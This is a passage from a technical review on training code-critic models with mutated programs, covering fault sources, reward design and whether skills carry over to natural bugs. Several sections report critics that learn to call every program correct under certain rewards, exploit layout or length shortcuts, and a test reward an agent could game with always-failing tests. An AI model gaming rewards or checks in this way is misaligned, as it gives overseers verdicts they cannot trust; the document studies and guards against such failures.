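Counting the lines in a model's repair would give a different answer, because models tend to rewrite more than necessary. In that benchmark, the prompt asked for minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex's programs passed the tests 76% of the time, but its edit precision, roughly the share of its edits that the repair required, was only 40%.

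Under this definition, an easy way to improve the training data may be to mutate a model's correct solutions as well as the original reference program, so that the mutants resemble what the model writes. For example, one solution to this task might be `sorted(numbers)[-1]`, and an operator that replaces integers with 0 turns it into the fault above.

Other kinds of fault still cannot be made with a one-place edit. The table shows which kinds can, with examples based on `largest` and on `passes`, which should return True if a score and a bonus add up to at least 50.

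| Kind of fault | Example | Can a one-place edit produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread specification, small | `passes` requires more than 50 | Yes, by changing one sign |
| Misread specification, large | `largest` returns the number furthest from zero | No, both sides of the comparison change |
| Wrong algorithm | `largest` compares each number only with the one before it | No |
| Missing case | A version that should return `None` for an empty list crashes instead | Yes, if the reference program has a separate check to delete |
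| Invented interface | The code calls `numbers.maximum()`, which Python lists do not have | Only with a rule that makes up names |

Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *SWE-Synth* from pydantic, a Python library that checks data. They emptied the methods of a class that encodes data as text and had a language model rewrite them. One version left out the error handling around the decoding step. Another called `b64encode` and `b64decode` instead of the original `encodebytes` and `decodebytes`. The two pairs produce slightly different output, and a test failed.

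Pham and colleagues argue that traditional mutation struggles with faults that span several places, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Their argument fits the confused encoding functions, since reproducing that fault takes two matching replacements and some knowledge of which functions people mix up. It fits the missing error handling less well, because *SWE-Hub* has a rule that removes error handling.

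### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that add code, the kind of change fixed rules handle worst. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs, using more than 700,000 mutants. Its main measure, the *real-bug detection rate*, is based on whether the tests that reveal a real bug also detect the mutants made for it. The rate was 76.47% for mutants written by language models and 44.15% for rule-based ones.

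The tools behind these averages differ widely. PIT reached 40.1%, even with all its operators switched on, while Major reached 66.9%. The best combination, the researchers' own prompt with DeepSeek-V3, reached 91.1%. Switching from PIT to Major would gain a trainer about as much as switching from Major to that combination.

The mutants also differed in their text. Nearly 70% of Major's were a single edit away from the original syntax tree, compared with 38% for one of the model-based methods. Major's mutants introduced 2 kinds of syntax element that the original code lacked, while the most varied sets from language models introduced 49. These textual differences are better evidence for someone training a critic than the detection rate, which reflects only how the mutants behave.

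However, language models produce more useless mutants than rules do. On average, their share of mutants that didn't compile was 32.73 percentage points higher, their share of duplicates 9.38 points higher, and their share of equivalent mutants 3.64 points higher. With GPT-4o, 76.4% of the mutants compiled, compared with 97.6% with Major. Calls to methods that don't exist were one of the two most common causes of compilation failure in the GPT models' mutants, so invented interfaces appear even when a model is used to write realistic faults.

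A compiler and a text comparison can remove the uncompilable and duplicate mutants before a critic is trained, so these waste little more than computing time. The equivalent mutants are a more serious problem because they can be mislabeled as faulty. The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may produce fewer unusable mutants.

Larger edits also make it harder to locate the fault. When a model rewrites four lines, only one of the changes may be wrong. To check for this, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tries every combination of restoring some but not all of the changed lines, and runs the tests on each. If any partial repair passes, the benchmark discards the example, because some of its changes were harmless. With b changed lines there are 2ᵇ − 2 combinations, or 14 for four lines but more than a billion for 30, so for its largest blocks the benchmark restores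 only one line at a time.

### Learning from past fixes

A general-purpose model asked for a bug can rely only on what it learned about bugs in training. Many of the same researchers later built SMART, which gives the model real examples (Wang et al., *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*). SMART first divides a Java method into blocks of related code, such as a loop and the declarations just before it. For each block, it searches 130,000 real bug fixes for repaired code that looks similar, then adds the faulty and fixed versions to the prompt. It also uses a model fine-tuned on 13,760 mutants that were coupled to real bugs in other projects.

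In one example, SMART found a past bug in which a programmer had confused the columns and rows of a table. It then changed a call that counts a dataset's rows to one that counts its columns. A tool with fixed rules could make that edit only if someone had already listed the two methods as easy to confuse.

SMART had a detection rate of 92.61% on 1,991 real bugs. The earlier prompt had reached 91.1% with DeepSeek-V3, but it reached only 57.86% in this comparison, which used different bugs and mostly much smaller models. Detection rates from separate experiments are therefore not comparable.

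Wang and colleagues also measured how similar each mutant was to its bug. If Fₘ is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and F_b the set that fail on the bug, the *Ochiai coefficient* is

|Fₘ ∩ F_b| / √(|Fₘ| × |F_b|).

The coefficient is 1 if the mutant and the bug make the same tests fail and 0 if they share no failing tests. If a bug makes 4 tests fail, a mutant makes 9 fail, and 3 tests fail for both, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. SMART raised the average from 0.26 to 0.38. If a mutant and a bug made the same number of tests fail, 0.38 would mean that 38% of each one's failing tests were shared. So even SMART's mutants usually behave quite differently from the bugs they are compared with.

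Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, train a model with only 9 billion parameters to reverse bug fixes. They collected 13,407 fixes from 688 software projects. For each fix, the model received the whole repaired file and learned to produce the edit that restores the fault. It was given no hint about the location, so it had to learn where programmers make mistakes as well as what kinds they make. The trained model can propose faults for any file, and the system keeps those that make a passing test fail.

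In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and another model makes it. Chen and colleagues word the description as an ordinary edit request, with no mention of a bug, so that the other model doesn't just insert one of its own typical bugs. Within five attempts, SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable, non-trivial fault for 94% of the files, compared with 73% for the direct version.

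Reversed bug fixes address the two main weaknesses of fixed mutation rules, because they can add code and follow the mix of faults in real projects. But they come from bugs that developers found and repaired, mostly in code written by people, so there is no particular reason to expect a generator trained on them to reproduce the mistakes a language model makes when it misunderstands a task.

### Whether people can tell injected bugs from natural ones

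Pham and colleagues asked 11 people with Python experience to tell real bugs from bugs that had arisen when a model rewrote a function or class. Each bug came with its fix, the error log and a short description written by another model. The participants were right in 55% of their 377 answers, when guessing would give about 50%.

Participants judged 65% of the real bugs to be real, but also 55% of the injected ones, so they had at most a slight ability to tell the two kinds apart. They were right more often about real bugs, but this doesn't mean that real bugs are easier to recognise, because participants answered "real" 60% of the time. The same model wrote the descriptions for both kinds, which may have helped to hide the difference.

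Chen and colleagues showed three software engineers an injected bug next to a real one from the same part of a project and asked which they would be more likely to meet in practice. The engineers chose the injected bug in 55.9% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. A general-purpose model that rewrote the code without special training scored 51.8% at best. Models told to put a bug into existing code scored much lower.

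The engineers were judging whether a bug looked typical, and real bugs are sometimes strange, so a score above 50% can't mean that the injected bugs are more real than real ones. Bugs that look natural to an engineer may still differ from real bugs in how hard they are to fix. Four language models fixed between 17% and 37% of the SWE-at-Scale+ bugs, but between 70% and 97% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. Some of the gap may come from the bug reports, which a model had written for the injected bugs, or from the models having seen the public bugs during training.

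Neither experiment included mutants made by fixed rules, so there is no comparable figure for them. Fooling people also isn't enough to make injected bugs suitable for training a critic, because a model that sees thousands of them can pick up regularities that a person who sees 34 would miss. A trainer can check for such regularities by fitting a separate classifier to distinguish injected faults from natural ones in similar code. If the classifier succeeds on projects it hasn't seen, the critic could learn to rely on the same regularities.

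### Choosing a source of faults

It is reasonable to train and test a critic on faults that arose in the same way as the code it will judge. Rule-based mutants can then supply the kinds of small fault that are scarce among them.

| Code the critic will judge | Main source of faults | Useful rule-based mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions by a language model | The model's own failed attempts at tasks with good tests | Any that apply to its correct solutions |
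| Changes to large projects by coding agents | Functions that the same model has rewritten and that now fail a test | Deleted checks and error handling |
| Changes to large projects by people | Reversed fixes, or a generator trained on them | Wrong variables, wrong constants and deletions |

None of the studies above trained a critic on each source and compared the results, so this rule is inferred from how closely each source resembles real faults. Failed attempts and rewritten functions also seldom identify the exact line at fault, so one-place mutants should make up a larger share of the training data if the trainer wants to reward a critic for locating the fault. The share should also be larger if the main aim is to teach tracing, because how realistic the fault looks then matters less.

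To decide how common each kind of fault should be in the training data, the trainer can collect about a hundred natural faults from the kind of code in question, find the smallest correction for each, and sort the faults into the kinds described above. If half are missing cases, deleted checks should be common in the training data. If most are wrong algorithms, adding more operators won't help much, and the trainer should work on collecting failed attempts instead.

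## Training a critic on mutants

Anyone training a critic on labelled faults also has to decide what the critic should output, how to reward it, how many correct programs to include and which programs to reserve for testing. These choices can matter as much as the faults. In one experiment, a critic trained on mutants called every program correct, while another trained on the same mutants with a different reward called about half of the correct programs faulty.

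### What the critic should output

A critic can give a verdict, a location, an explanation or a counterexample. Mutants make some of these much easier to check than others.

| Output | How the trainer can check it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Compare it with the label | On a balanced set, guessing is right half the time |
| Location | Compare it with the edited line | A repair on another line may be just as good |
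| Explanation | Ask a person or another model | The grader may accept a plausible but wrong reason |
| Counterexample | Run it on the mutant and the reference program | It can support only the verdict "faulty" |

Rewarding a critic for locating the bug can go wrong even in tiny programs. The mutant of `largest` that starts with the last number of the list instead of the first never checks the first number. Either restoring the original first line or starting the loop at the first number would repair it. A reward that accepts only the edited line would penalize a critic for pointing to the loop. A fairer reward would accept any line where some edit makes the program pass its tests, but finding such edits takes more computation.

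Explanations are harder to grade because there are many ways to describe a fault, but the grader can compare them with the known edit. A trainer can also make part of the explanation checkable by asking for a failing input, the output the specification requires, and the output the program gives. For the mutant that skips the second number, a good answer would be the input `[1, 3, 2]`, the required output 3, and the actual output 2. Running the original program and the mutant confirms all three, and a critic that gets the mutant's output right has probably traced the code.

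The verdict "correct" can't be checked this way, because a correct program has no counterexample. A reward therefore has to treat the two verdicts differently, which can make the critic useless.

### Worked examples, then rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows a model programs along with the answers it should give. For mutants, these answers come from the tests that kill them. But the model then learns to imitate one particular input when many others would also kill the mutant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the trainer rewards any valid counterexample.

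*Honesty Is a Race*, by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, describes critics trained with one method and then the other. The 7,358 mutants come from 726 of the 974 problems in the MBPP benchmark. The mutation tool swapped comparison, arithmetic and Boolean operators, shifted constants, ranges and indices by one, and dropped conditions.

One reference program calculates a term of an arithmetic progression, a sequence that grows by a fixed step:

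```python
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 1) * d
    return tn
```

The mutant subtracts 2 instead of 1. Given the call `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, the reference program returns 9 and the mutant returns 7, so the call is a valid counterexample.

The supervised stage used 1,059 examples. Of these, 545 were correct programs, one per problem, and 514 were mutants paired with a failing call, one for each problem where a killing test supplied a usable call. The critic was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised its catch rate from 62% to 66%, the share of correct programs it called correct from 71% to 80%, and the share of its counterexamples that worked from 61% to 73.5%.

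After the same training, a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, had a catch rate of 65% and classified 74% of correct programs as correct. Its counterexamples worked 70.8% of the time.

Both fine-tuned models begin their answers with the verdict, so they cannot write out a trace of the code first. This format is poor for teaching a critic to trace code, and a trainer who wants that skill should probably put the verdict last.

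### Correct programs and the split

Half of the 11,076 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage contained correct programs. Each problem had one reference program but several mutants, so Bottman and Oblomkov balanced the two by repeating the reference programs. Each appeared about ten times on average. A model could therefore memorise the 545 correct programs. Adding other correct solutions to the same problems would make this harder, as would adding mutants that a tool has proved equivalent to the reference program.

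An even split of faulty and correct programs is convenient for training, but real code may contain far fewer faults. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones. If half of the programs are faulty, 80% of its flags are right. If one program in ten is faulty, only 31% are right, because most of the flags fall on correct programs. A trainer who expects faults to be rare should therefore penalize false alarms more heavily or require stronger evidence before the critic reports a fault.

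The trainer also has to keep related programs together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If the reference version of `tn_ap` is in the training set and its mutant is in the test set, a critic that has memorized the original can spot the fault by comparing the two. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided this by splitting the problems before choosing programs. They trained on 545 problems and tested on 337 mutants from the other 181, pairing each mutant with a copy of its reference program.

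Training programs can leak information about similar test programs even if nobody copies any code. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) started with 170 real Java methods that had thrown exceptions, such as null-pointer errors, and their repairs. It gave these to a language model as examples for writing 4,275 new pairs of faulty and repaired methods, then trained classifiers on the new pairs and tested the classifiers on the real methods.

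The measure of success was ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen faulty method a higher fault score than a randomly chosen repaired one, so guessing scores 0.5. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.57 to 0.59 when its training data left out every pair derived from the bugs in the test set, and 0.83 when the data included those pairs. Yet every generated method shared fewer than half of its five-token sequences with the closest real method.

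A mutant with a single change shares nearly all of its text with the reference program, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set could inflate a critic's score. The reference program, all its mutants and any other solutions to the same problem should go in the same set. If a model wrote the mutants from examples of real bugs, those examples should go in that set too.

### When calling everything correct pays

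In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic received a reward of b for the verdict "correct", whether or not the program was correct. It received r for "faulty" with a valid counterexample and nothing for "faulty" with an invalid one. It therefore always earned b for wrongly calling a mutant "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov could have used the labels to withhold this reward, but they wanted each mutant to stand for a natural fault that the available tests miss.

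They trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model gives n answers about one mutant. In k of them it says "correct", and in the other n − k it says "faulty" and offers a counterexample that works with probability p. An attempt at a counterexample earns pr on average, so the expected average reward of the group is

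(k × b + (n − k) × pr) / n.

Subtracting this average from b gives the expected advantage of saying "correct", and subtracting it from pr gives that of attempting a counterexample:

- "correct": (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- "faulty" with a counterexample: k/n × (pr − b)

The two always have opposite signs. In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training favours the counterexamples if pr is greater than b and the verdict "correct" if b is greater.

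For the Qwen model, p was 0.735, and b was 0.3 in every run. With r = 0.51, the average reward for attempting a counterexample was 0.375. If three of eight answers said "correct" and five attempted a counterexample, the average reward would be about 0.347, giving "correct" an advantage of −0.047 and an attempt an advantage of +0.028. With r = 0.388, the average reward for an attempt was only 0.285, and the same mix of answers would give advantages of +0.009 and −0.006. This value of r still rewards a working counterexample more than an unchecked verdict, but it trains the model to stop looking for faults. The two choices have equal average rewards when r is 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41.

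This calculation depends on how the algorithm scales the rewards. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which moves the break-even point. Bottman and Oblomkov left out this division, so their threshold does not apply directly to standard implementations.

### What the rewards produced

The table shows the last evaluation of every reinforcement learning run on code. The first row for each model gives its results before that training.

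| Model | pr/b | Steps | Catch rate | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | before | 0 | 66% | 80% |
| | 0.50 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| | 0.80 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| | 0.95 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| | 1.25 | 100 | 39% | 97% |
| | 2.00 | 100 | 74% | 79% |
| | 3.00 | 100 | 93% | 45% |
| | 1.25, mutants only | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before | 0 | 65% | 74% |
| | 0.80 | 30 | 1% | 100% |
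| | 0.95 | 100 | 3% | 100% |
| | 1.25 | 200 | 49% | 94% |
| | 1.60 | 100 | 58% | 86% |
| | 2.00 | 100 | 66% | 78% |
| | 3.00 | 100 | 87% | 52% |

Below a ratio of 1, both models ended up calling nearly every program correct, and the Qwen model's catch rate fell to 0% within 20 steps in all three runs. At a ratio of 3, the models caught most mutants but also called about half of the correct programs faulty. When the Qwen model trained only on mutants, it learned to call everything faulty.

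The best ratio tested was 2, and its gains were modest. The average of the two percentages in the table rose from 73% to 76.5% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 72% for Phi. Each percentage has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, and each setting had only one run, or *seed*, so these gains could be partly luck. The share of counterexamples that worked rose more clearly, from 73% to 80% for Qwen and from 71% to 77% for Phi. The runs are stronger evidence of how a reward can harm a critic than of how much reinforcement learning can improve one. The models were also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

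### Why correct programs affect the verdict on faulty ones

In the run at 1.25, the Qwen model's catch rate fell from 66% to 0% in 30 steps before climbing back to 39%, even though the ratio favoured counterexamples. Comparing pr with b doesn't explain this. The correct programs that made up the other half of the training data caused the fall. The model rightly learned to output "correct" more often on those programs, but it also began to do so on mutants.

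Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition that includes this effect. The catch rate starts to rise only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate of the counterexamples, weighted towards mutants on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ is the pull of the correct programs. Let h be the probability that the model calls a given program faulty. GRPO learns about the verdict only when a group contains both verdicts, so each program gets the weight h(1 − h). This is 1/4 if the model is evenly divided and 0 if it always gives the same answer. If W꜀ is the total weight of the correct programs and W_f that of the faulty ones, then for these code runs

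κ = s × W꜀/W_f.

The factor s measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on faulty ones, compared with an update on other faulty programs. It would be 0 if the model adjusted its verdicts on correct and faulty programs independently, and 1 if it treated all programs alike. For the Qwen model, s was 0.89 and the ratio of weights was 1.04, which gives a κ of about 0.92. Since p̃ was 0.67 rather than 0.735, the catch rate should rise from the start only if pr/b exceeds about 2.1.

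The runs are consistent with this. At 1.25 and 2, the Qwen model's catch rate fell at first, then recovered as its judgments of the correct programs settled and those programs had less effect on training. At 3, the catch rate rose immediately. In the run with only mutants, where κ was 0, it reached 92% after ten steps, compared with 26% when the data included correct programs.

Training on faulty programs also affects how the model judges correct ones. When the reward for finding faults is large enough, its push towards "faulty" outweighs what the model learns from correct programs, and false alarms increase. Based on the measured values, this happens above a ratio of about 2.2, barely higher than the ratio at which the catch rate rises from the start. Almost no reward would therefore have improved the catch rate from the first step without also causing more false alarms. Because s was close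 to 1, the early updates mostly changed how often the model said "faulty" overall, rather than how well it told the programs apart.

### Keeping a critic from bluffing

A trainer who uses killed mutants can easily avoid much of this trouble by rewarding "correct" only when the label agrees. The critic then earns nothing for calling a mutant "correct", so any real chance of finding a counterexample is worth taking. Under the same approximation, the Qwen model's catch rate would start to rise at a ratio of about 1 instead of about 2.1. The ratio at which false alarms would start to rise also falls to about 1, so a sensible first setting would make pr roughly equal to b. None of the code runs tried this reward, and it relies on good labels. If the trainer labels surviving mutants "correct", the critic again earns a reward for missing a fault.

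Where the labels are unreliable, as with natural code, the trainer can measure p before training and set r well above b/p. Checking the counterexamples also helps, because the model gets better at finding them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They compared rewarding the model when its justification passed a check with rewarding it at random, at its initial success rate. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the check recovered from an early fall and gave the right verdict on 68% to 85% of the statements that did not follow. All four runs with random rewards fell to 1% or less.

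The puzzle results also suggest starting with a generous reward for justified answers and lowering it once the success rate has risen. On the harder puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule ended with success rates of 78% to 82%, while three that used the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. Nobody has tested the schedule on code, where a generous reward could also cause false alarms.

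A collapsed critic may still be able to recognise faults. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity on the easier puzzles before reinforcement learning. The classifier still ranked the two kinds of statement correctly 92% to 99% of the time in the ten models that later collapsed. The reward had changed the answers but left most of the underlying distinction intact. If the same is true of code, a critic that finds nothing wrong might need a better reward more than better mutants.

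### Shortcuts that mutants invite

Even with a well-chosen reward, a critic can learn to recognise mutants without learning to find faults. The simplest clue is the layout left by the code printer. The trainer can remove this clue by printing mutants and reference programs with the same function. To check whether the critic relies on it, the trainer can show the critic the same correct programs in their original and reprinted layouts. If the critic raises more false alarms on the reprinted programs, it has learned to associate the printer's layout with faults.

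Edits can also look unnatural. Programmers often write `(n - 1) * d` in functions like `tn_ap`, so `(n - 2) * d` looks wrong to anyone who knows the formula, even without a calculation. A model may also have memorized the original solution, since MBPP is public. One control is to add correct programs that look equally odd, such as `50 <= total` in place of `total >= 50`, or the version of `largest` that needlessly compares the first number with itself. Another is a baseline that flags whichever program gets a lower probability from a language model. If this baseline does nearly as well as the critic, the critic's score is poor evidence that it can trace code.

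Names and comments create a different problem because they are often legitimate evidence. A function called `largest` that returns the smallest number really is suspicious. But if the name gives away every fault, the critic never has to follow the loop. The trainer can rename the variables and remove the comments in some of the programs, while keeping a separate specification:

```python
def f(a):
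    x = a[0]
    for y in a[1:]:
        if y < x:
            x = y
    return x
```

This program is faulty if the specification is "return the largest number" and correct if it is "return the smallest number". Reversing the comparison sign reverses both labels. The two programs and two specifications make four examples, two correct and two faulty, and a critic that reads only the code or only the specification can get no more than half of them right. This control also removes any advantage a critic could get from the printer or from odd-looking edits. It works only for mutants that solve another sensible task, so it can't replace the rest of the data.

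The last shortcut appears when the critic can see a mutant and its reference program side by side. Eslamloo and Roy tested this by showing models a real Java method before and after its repair and asking which version was faulty. Guessing would be right half the time. The table compares two small models trained on the generated pairs, a rule that always picks the shorter method, and three general-purpose models without special training.

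| Judge | All 170 pairs | 36 pairs where the repair added no length |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter method is faulty | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| CodeBERT | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| CodeT5 | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 97.2% |

Repairs often add a check, and in 78.8% of the pairs the repaired method was longer, so the rule that uses only length beat both trained models. On pairs without this clue, the trained models did no better than guessing. They had apparently learned how repairs usually change a method rather than what was wrong with it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well on those pairs, so the code contained enough information to find the fault.

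But even these stronger models did much better when they saw both versions. When they saw one method at a time, along with the type of exception to look for, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right only about 69% of the time. They flagged nearly all the faulty methods, but also 59% of the repaired ones. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, because a repaired method can still throw the same exception elsewhere. Even so, success at comparing two versions is weak evidence of how well a model will judge a program by itself.

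Most mutants that change one place in a program barely change its length, but deletion operators always shorten it. A trainer who uses many deletions should include correct programs that are shorter than usual and check how well length alone predicts the labels. If the critic will judge single programs, the trainer should show it only one version at a time.

Code reviewers normally see what changed, so if every change in a review critic's training data turns a correct program into a mutant, the critic will learn to treat every change as a fault. The trainer can prevent this by reversing half of the pairs, so that some changes repair a fault, or by adding harmless changes. When the task is to choose between two programs, the trainer should also show them in both orders. Llama 3.3 70B was right 97.8% of the time when the faulty method came first, but only 62.8% when it came second.

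### Rewarding a model for its tests

A counterexample shows that one program is faulty. A trainer can instead reward the model for writing a test that catches many faulty programs, which uses mutants for their original purpose of grading tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter coding agent this way. For each reported bug in a software project, the agent writes a repair and a test. Training rewards correct repairs and tests that expose incorrect ones.

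The system makes variants of the agent's repair with fixed mutation operators and with a separate language model. It also collects the agent's other attempts at the same bug. The benchmark's own tests, which the agent never sees, decide which of these programs are wrong, and the system leaves out any that pass. Let S be the set of wrong programs and K the ones that the agent's test catches. The reward for the test is

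|K|/|S| + 0.5 if K = S, + h.

The term h is −0.5 if the test accepts an incorrect repair by the agent, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. A test that classifies the agent's repair correctly earns 0.75 if it catches six of eight wrong programs and 1.5 if it catches all eight. A correct repair earns 3, so the agent can't score higher by writing a good test for a bad repair than by repairing the code correctly.

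This formula penalizes false alarms only lightly. A test that runs the repaired code and then always fails would catch every wrong program. Even after the deduction for rejecting a correct repair, it would earn 1.25, more than the genuine test that caught six of eight. The agent didn't learn to do this. Mohsin and colleagues found that its tests accepted correct repairs more often after reinforcement learning than before. But someone using a similar reward for a critic should give no reward to a test that the reference program fails.

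A test can contain several assertions, each of which checks one result, so the training also divides the credit among them. If all kinds of fault have equal weight, each mutant is worth one unit, which is shared by the assertions that catch it. Suppose a test for `largest` has one assertion with `[1, 3, 2]` and another with `[3, 1, 2]`. Both catch the less-than mutant, so each gets half a unit. Only the first catches the mutant that skips the second number, so it gets that whole unit too, for three-quarters of the total credit. This encourages the agent to add assertions that catch mutants the others miss.

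Reinforcement learning raised the share of incorrect repairs that the agent's tests rejected from 73.0% to 87.4%, measured on a fixed collection of repairs for 270 bugs outside the training data. The share of bugs that the agent fixed at the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%. When the agent was rewarded only for correct repairs, its overall improvement in judging repairs was about a third as large, so most of the improvement seems to have come from grading the tests.

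*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives another reason to grade tests against several wrong programs. The researchers collected model-written tests meant to reproduce reported bugs and kept the 1,104 that failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair. They then ran these tests on flawed versions of the repair written by a language model. The half that rejected more of these versions raised the share of bugs a coding agent fixed by 8.5 percentage points, while the other half made no difference even though those tests also detected the original bug.

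The experiment also showed a risk in letting one model write both the code and the test. When an agent wrote both, the code and the test were both wrong in 19.9% of cases, nearly twice the rate expected if the mistakes were independent. A model that has misunderstood a task tends to write a test that repeats the misunderstanding. Mutants made from a trusted reference program are useful here because their labels don't depend on the model's reading of the task.

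## Whether skill learned on mutants carries over to natural faults

Bottman and Oblomkov tested their critics on mutants from the same tool that made the training mutants. A critic can do well on such a test and still miss the faults that people and models make by accident. The obvious way to check whether skill carries over is to train one critic on mutants and another on natural faults, then test both on new natural faults. A limited search found no such experiment with a 2026 frontier model. The nearest evidence comes from smaller models, and it conflicts. A correctness signal fitted on mutants transferred badly, while repair agents seemed to learn about as much from rule-based faults as from real ones.

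### A correctness signal fitted on mutants

The most direct test is in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, published by Francisco Ribeiro and colleagues in August 2026. They used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads a property of a text from a model's internal numbers. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every piece of the text. The team collected hidden states for correct and faulty programs and subtracted one average from the other:

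v = average for correct programs − average for faulty programs.

The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new program with hidden state h gets the score

s = (h · v) / |v|,

which is higher the further h lies along v. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for correct programs and (1, 1) for faulty ones. Then v is (2, 0). A program at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 and one at (1.5, 9) scores 1.5, so the probe prefers the program at (2.5, 4). The other number has no effect because it doesn't separate the two groups.

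The team used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two Python benchmarks: HumanEval, with 164 self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks that use external libraries. Each pair used to fit a probe contained a reference program and a faulty one. For some probes, the faulty program was a natural failure, meaning a model's own attempt that failed the tests, and for others it was a mutant. The 20 mutation operators covered all seven main families, and the tool checked types before each edit. The team kept only killed mutants, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

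The probes fitted on mutants correctly told the reference program from the mutant in 83.3% of held-out pairs from BigCodeBench and 71.6% of those from HumanEval, compared with 50% for guessing. The team then used the probes to score four independent attempts at each task, only one of them correct, and checked whether the correct one scored highest.

| Faulty programs used for fitting | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
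|---|---|---|
| Natural failures from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Natural failures from MBPP+, another benchmark | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Pairs generated entirely by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Mutants from the same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Those mutants plus rewritten copies | 19.0% | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

On BigCodeBench, the probe fitted on mutants scored 19.6% when choosing among four programs, which is worse than guessing. Its earlier score of 83.3% came from choosing between two programs, so the drop exaggerates the loss. A fairer comparison is with the probe fitted on natural failures, which scored 56.7% on the same four-program test, 37.1 points higher. On HumanEval, the gap between the two probes was only 5.2 points.

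These figures are averages over the four models and over several prompts and ways of reading the hidden states. On HumanEval, the probes fitted on mutants ranged from 37.8% for CodeLlama to 60.7% for Qwen. On BigCodeBench, none of the four models averaged more than 22.7%.

### Where the loss comes from

Part of the BigCodeBench loss comes from choosing the wrong layer. The team fitted a separate direction at each layer, then used the layer that did best on a small validation set. When that set contained mutants, the team ended up with a layer that was good at spotting mutants. Using natural attempts for validation instead raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%, which closes a little over a third of the gap.

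The mutant probe's direction was also worse. Even at the layer with the best test score, it reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the probe fitted on natural failures. On HumanEval, using natural attempts to choose the layer raised the score only from 47.6% to 48.6%.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to make the mutants look less like their reference programs. A larger model rewrote each mutant with different names and structure, and the team kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. Adding these rewrites made almost no difference. The team concludes that the problem is the kind of contrast, because a signal tuned to separate a program from an altered copy of itself isn't necessarily suited to judging an independent attempt.

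That explanation is plausible, but the team rewrote the mutants and not the reference programs, so a probe could learn to label rewritten code as faulty. Rewriting both programs in each pair would be a stronger control.

The natural failures may also have had an unfair advantage, because they differ from the reference programs in style as well as correctness. A probe fitted on them could succeed partly by recognising how a benchmark's reference programs are written, which would help wherever the correct candidate in the test has the same style. The weaker results for pairs from other sources are consistent with this, though they could equally reflect the change of task. However, mutants from the same BigCodeBench tasks did worse than natural failures from MBPP+.

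The benchmarks may differ because models make different kinds of faults on each. A wrong condition or index can break a short HumanEval function, and mutation operators produce many faults of that sort. Code that calls several libraries can also fail because it uses the wrong method or omits a required step, and fixed operators can imitate only some of those mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't sort the failures by kind, so this explanation is a guess.

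### Why a probe is not a trained critic

Fitting a probe finds one direction in the activations a model already computes, while training a critic changes how the model computes them. A bad direction therefore doesn't prove that training on mutants would produce a bad critic.

The probe also judges a program without writing anything, so it can't choose an input, trace the code step by step or propose a counterexample. The case for a shared skill rests on this kind of tracing, which the experiment didn't let the models do.

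The results matter more for critics that give a verdict immediately. Like the probe, these critics have to learn some internal difference between correct and faulty programs, and training on mutants may teach them one that works only for altered copies. High accuracy on held-out mutants wouldn't rule this out, because the probe was highly accurate on them too. The four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the loss may differ in current models.

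### Repair agents trained on rule-based faults

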